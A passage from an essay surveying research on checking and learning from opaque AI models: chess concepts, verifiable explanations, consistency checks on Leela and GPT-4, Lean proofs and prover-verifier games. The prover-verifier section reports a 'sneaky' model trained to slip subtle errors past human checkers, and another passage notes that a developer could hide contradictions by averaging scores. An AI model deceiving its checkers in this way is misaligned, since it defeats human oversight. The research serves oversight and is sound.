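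The chess results fit both views. AlphaZero acquired many human concepts without any human games, which the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, but some of them became harder to recover as it grew stronger, in line with Olah's sketch. Chess, however, has fixed rules that make certain concepts useful to every good player. In an X-ray, many different patterns can predict the same label equally well, and nothing forces a network to use the ones a radiologist would. Whether a model's concepts match people's may depend more on how tightly the task and the data constrain a good solution than on how capable the model is.

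### New words for machine concepts

When a machine's concept has no human counterpart, Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing a word for it. Chess players similarly say "fork" when one piece attacks two others, which would otherwise take a sentence to describe. A new word can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse", and it can discourage wishful thinking. When researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether reviews were positive, they named it the "sentiment neuron". A label such as "sentiment_M" would remind readers that the machine's concept of sentiment probably differs from theirs.

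A useful word also needs the right level of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, because it would hardly ever apply. The word "thing" applies to everything, so it conveys almost no information. The paper places words for machine concepts between a complete account of a network's calculations, which is too detailed to reuse, and a bare record of its inputs and outputs.

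Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe anything with existing words, even if it takes a paragraph, but think the descriptions would be too cumbersome to work with. They also concede that having a word for a concept does not mean understanding it, which is a more serious difficulty. For example, a player could give AlphaZero's cross-board manoeuvre a name and still not recognise the next instance of it.

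They tried the idea on a language model by adding new words to its vocabulary and adjusting only the numbers that represent them. Two of the words conveyed human concepts to the model: the length of a response and the variety among responses. Only "good_M" was for conveying a concept from the model to people. It stands for the model's own notion of a good response, and people can study the responses the word produces to work out that notion.

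In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked models to define the new words the researchers had introduced. They checked each definition by putting it into a prompt and measuring whether it changed the model's behaviour in the intended way. Some definitions contained what they call machine-only synonyms, which seem unrelated to people but affect the model similarly. A definition can therefore change the model's behaviour as intended and still mean nothing to a reader. To test whether people understand a new word, researchers would have to show them examples of it and ask them to pick out others.

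### Models as teachers

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's continuations but couldn't test their own moves against it. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try a move and see how AlphaZero replies. Someone who preferred to capture on h5 could then find out how Black defends. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes that a language model hold a conversation with the user, keep track of what she understands, and adapt its explanations to her.

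How much needs explaining depends on the learner. In the AlphaZero study, researchers recruited champions because they thought the new ideas might lie just beyond what such players could find by themselves. An amateur would first need many concepts that every grandmaster has, and would not learn them from AlphaZero's continuations.

So far there is little evidence that models can do this teaching unaided. In the retinal study, people turned the network's visualisations into lessons and discarded those that failed. In the chess study, researchers built the search for concepts and chose which ones to teach. In the experiment on faulty circuits, language models wrote the lessons themselves, but people who read them did not do significantly better than people who studied alone. A conversation might work better than a fixed text, since a confused learner could ask questions, but that experiment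 did not test conversations.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives up completeness for interaction, and that it is less suitable when the stakes are high and the model may be deceptive. Someone who lacks a concept is unlikely to notice that a lesson about it is wrong. The ophthalmologists could rely on their lesson because Delavari and colleagues had already checked each difference against patients of known sex. A grandmaster who doubts the queen's retreat can test it by playing the position out.

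## Checking a prediction without being able to make it

A person can check a move they could not have found by playing the position out. On many tasks, checking an answer takes much less work than producing it. Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A person dividing by each prime number in turn would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. If the model answers "83 × 97", the person can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in work grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Nobody knows how to factorise a well-chosen thousand-digit number with existing computers, but any laptop can multiply its factors in an instant.

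The two factors prove that the answer is correct without showing how the model found it. The model might have tried every prime or remembered the answer from its training data, and the person checking the answer doesn't need to know which. The factors hardly explain the model, but they are more useful for deciding whether to accept its answer than a list of its reasons would be.

Checks like this often work in only one direction. If the model answers "79 × 101", she can multiply to get 7,979 and see that the answer is wrong, but she still doesn't know whether 8,051 is prime. If the model predicts that 8,053 is prime, she has no pair to multiply and would have to try dividing by all 24 primes up to 89 to confirm it.

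### Mazes and the cost of checking

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help a person and a model together outperform either alone only to the extent that the explanations let the person verify the model's answer. In their main example, a model predicts that a maze has a way out. A person given only that prediction must solve the maze herself or trust the prediction. If the model also draws the route, she only has to follow the line and check that it doesn't cross any walls.

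Explanations of the same type can differ in whether they let a reader check the prediction. A model asked where Einstein was born can highlight "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopaedia, which is enough to confirm the answer. A model that judges a film review positive can highlight praise for the special effects, but the reader still has to read the whole review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

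Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments. On 21 of them, including the fake hotel reviews, the explanations did not allow verification, and people with the model did no better than the better of the two alone. On five, the explanations allowed verification and the combination did better than either alone. On the remaining three, the combination did better even though the explanations did not allow verification, but it also did better when people saw only the model's answer and confidence, so the explanations were not needed for the gain. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

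They also show that a checkable model can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose a model classifies images into 1,000 categories and is right 10 per cent of the time, while a person is right 80 per cent of the time. If she can recognise the model's correct answers and solves the rest herself, she will be right on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent. The same arithmetic applies if the model outperforms her. If it is right 90 per cent of the time and she can solve half of the images it gets wrong, their combined accuracy is 95 per cent. If she can't do the task at all, accuracy stays at 90 per cent, but she knows which tenth of the answers to reject.

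She still needs to know what a correct answer looks like, so this doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' theorem about people who know nothing about the task. A drawn route helps only if it answers her question. If the maze has three exits and she wants the nearest one, a route to one exit doesn't show her whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would be enough, but in a maze with loops she would have to trust that each route was the shortest.

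*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used mazes to test how the effort of checking an answer affects *overreliance*, which is how often people accept a model's wrong answers. Each maze was a square grid with four possible exits, only one of which was real. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall. The five studies had 731 participants, and the table shows the first four.

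| What the researchers changed | New participants | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted the route, instead of giving only the answer | 340 | Lower on 50 × 50 mazes; no clear difference on 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 |
| Wrote the route out as "left, up, right" | 170 | Higher than with highlighting on 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 mazes, and no different from giving only the answer |
| Ended the highlighted route at the wall, or turned it blue from there on | 31 | Zero with the blue route |
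| Paid 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent | 114 | Lower |

On the largest mazes, the estimated effect of the highlighted route was 1.74, with a 95 per cent range from 0.89 to 2.76. These figures appear to be in log-odds, which would mean the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the route. In the fifth study, 76 people chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and a smaller payment for solving it with the route as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for the route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

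So people seem to check when checking takes much less effort than solving the problem, and when they would lose something by making a mistake. This may explain some of the disappointing results with other explanations. For example, reading a model's argument about a law school question takes about as much effort as answering the question.

The zero for the blue route is weaker evidence than it appears. Only 15 people saw the route, and the researchers could draw it only because they knew where the AI had gone wrong. A real model that detected the wall would presumably have gone round it. Vasconcelos and colleagues also started two similar studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early when the effect looked small. Many participants could find the answer by skimming, so highlighting it saved them little work.

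Everyone in these studies knew what a wall was and could have solved the mazes, given the time and the will to search. A doctor who can't tell a patient's sex from a retina has a different problem, because she doesn't know which features of the retina would indicate it.

### Catching a model in a contradiction

Even when nobody can check an individual answer, people may be able to show that two answers can't both be right. For example, if a model labels a photograph of someone's left retina "male" and one of their right retina "female", anyone who knows that both photographs come from the same patient can tell that the model made a mistake.

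In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turn this idea into a general method. They look for inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though the answers themselves are unknown, and test whether the model's answers are related in the same way. They tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). If White and Black swap positions, with everything else adjusted to match, the score should stay the same.

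| Change that should not affect the score | Positions | Score moved by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Playing Leela's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

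Large failures were rare but could matter. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force checkmate.

A failed check puts a minimum on the size of the mistake. Let *a* and *b* be the model's scores for two equivalent positions, and let *v* be the correct score for both. Then

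|a − v| + |b − v| ≥ |a − b|,

so at least one score is wrong by half the gap or more. If Leela gives one position 0.5 and its mirror image −0.3, at least one of those scores is off by 0.4. A beginner can establish this without any idea of who is winning. She can't tell which score is wrong, though, or why.

Passing the check proves much less than failing it. A program that gave every position a score of zero would pass all four tests in the table and be useless. A model can also pass by misjudging a position and its mirror image in the same way. A developer could guarantee a pass by averaging the two scores, which would hide the contradiction without necessarily bringing either score closer to the truth.

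Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of Leela's failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that repeatedly modified positions to make Leela's outputs inconsistent found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did.

Similar checks work on forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. A model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading language models of the time, and scored each contradiction from 0 to 1. The table gives the share that scored above 0.2.

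| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as sporting records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Forecasts of two events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 improved least on this check, and the researchers suggest that complicated rules may continue to expose errors as models get better. But the scoring also makes the results on this check look worse. The score is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of 0.04 gives a score of 0.2. For an event and its opposite to get the same score, their probabilities have to add up to 20 percentage points more or less than 100 per cent.

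Improving one kind of consistency did not improve the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but contradictions between rewordings rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Current models may do much better on all four checks, but they could still make errors that break no rule anyone has thought to test.

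### Proofs that nobody can survey

A mathematical proof can establish that an answer is correct, which no number of consistency checks can do. In principle, a reader who could never have found the proof can still follow it step by step. The proof of the four-colour theorem showed that this might not always work in practice. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. A single coloured map is easy to check by looking along its borders, but the theorem covers every possible map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to well over a thousand cases and having a computer check them.

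In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could read this proof through and confirm every step. He argued that accepting it would change what counts as a proof, because part of the evidence was that a computer had run correctly.

Formal proof answers part of this objection. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005 with Coq, a similar system. People still can't survey the whole proof, but they can trust a small checker used for thousands of other theorems instead of a program written for this one.

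This matters more now that models write proofs faster than experts can read them. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants a week to get their models to solve ten research-level questions. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

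In August 2026, OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said that each one solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. Quartz (2026) reports that the company released a 249-page manuscript and Lean versions of all ten proofs. The Lean files contained no uses of "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing step. That is a good sign, but a reader should also run the files through Lean and list the axioms they rely on, since a file can assume a claim as an axiom without using "sorry".

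Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a model tries to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, such as 11 and 13, and writes: "For every number N, there is a prime p such that, if p is greater than N, p + 2 is also prime." Lean would accept a very short proof of this, because p = 3 always works. If N is 3 or more, then 3 is not greater than N, so the condition doesn't apply. If N is smaller, the statement holds because 3 + 2 is 5, which is prime. The intended statement, that for every N there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime, is still an open problem.

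Checking a statement usually takes far less reading than checking a proof, but the checker must understand the subject. OpenAI's ten results needed this check because the model itself wrote the Lean versions, after people had used it to prepare the manuscript, according to text quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

A proof that passes all these checks may still leave mathematicians dissatisfied. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston thought the dispute over the four-colour theorem arose because mathematicians wanted to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about its truth. A Lean certificate does not provide that understanding, just as Roycroft did not learn to play the ending from the endgame table.

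But a proof found by a machine can still be understandable. OpenAI says another of its models' results, a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. If mathematicians can use an idea from a proof on another problem, they have understood at least that idea, and using it successfully is better evidence of understanding than their opinion of how clear the proof is.

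### Training models to write checkable solutions

Most reasoning by language models is in ordinary prose, which no proof kernel can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make such reasoning easier for people and weaker models to check, a quality they call legibility. They first trained a model on school mathematics by rewarding it only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The Decoder reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on more legible ones.

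The researchers then trained two models against each other in rounds. In each round, a small model (the *verifier*) learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model (the *prover*) then wrote solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The next verifier trained on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

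Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them more accurately and quickly. By the end, they were as legible as the original model's solutions and considerably more accurate, though less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. The method worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It worked badly when the verifier was ten times smaller than the low end of that range or as large as the prover.

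The same training also produced a model that was good at deceiving people. Its sneaky solutions contained subtler errors in later rounds, and people caught fewer of them, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The participants could have solved these school problems themselves with more time, so the experiment shows that legibility helps people who are short of time. It might not help someone who lacks the necessary mathematics. The training also requires problems with known answers, which are scarce for the tasks where people most need help.

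Kirchner and colleagues suspected that much of the tax arose because the model had to use the same reasoning to find the answer and to persuade the verifier. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) separate these jobs. They train one model to solve problems as accurately as possible, then train a second, the translator, to turn the first model's fixed solutions into a checkable form.

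If this works, it gains accuracy but loses some faithfulness, since the translated solution need not follow the first model's route to the answer. This may not matter for a single decision. Fok and Weld argue that an unfaithful explanation is good enough if it lets a person verify the answer. Such an explanation is less useful to a developer who wants to know how the model will behave on the next problem.

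### Understanding the world through an opaque model

A scientist may want to use a model to understand a disease, as well as check its predictions about individual patients. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, is usually a bigger obstacle to this than not being able to see inside the model. One of her examples is a model that predicts schizophrenia, severe diabetes and other conditions more accurately than its rivals but is also more opaque. A doctor who read all of its weights still wouldn't know whether its patterns reflect the diseases or the way hospitals keep records.

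Sullivan contrasts this with a model that recognises skin cancer from photographs. It is opaque too, but doctors already have much evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. They need to know roughly what the model responds to, but not how it does each calculation. She therefore describes opacity as largely an external problem, about how a model relates to its subject.

The retinal study by Delavari and colleagues fits her argument well, since their tests on patients would have been just as informative wherever the proposed differences had come from. But the proposals came from visualisations of the network, so partly understanding how a model works can suggest what to test, even if only the test can reduce the link uncertainty.

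Critics reply that Sullivan's conclusion depends on what "understanding" means. If it means being able to explain a phenomenon, they argue, an opaque model isn't enough, however good the evidence linking the model to the phenomenon. A scientist might know that a model tracks a real feature of a disease and still be unable to explain how that feature leads to the symptoms.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's comparison of machine learning models with toy models, which are deliberately simple models that show how something could happen. Jensen instead treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe the patterns in a phenomenon without deriving them from a theory. On this view, a model fitted to patients' records has some connection with those patients from the start, though it may reflect the hospital's habits as much as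 the disease.

Sullivan has since argued that when mistakes would have serious consequences, scientists need stronger evidence for the link and more transparency about the model's inferences. Whatever the stakes, evidence about a general pattern may not be enough for an individual patient. A doctor may know that men's retinal vessels have more branches and that the model usually responds to this, but its prediction for a particular patient could still depend on a smudge on the lens.
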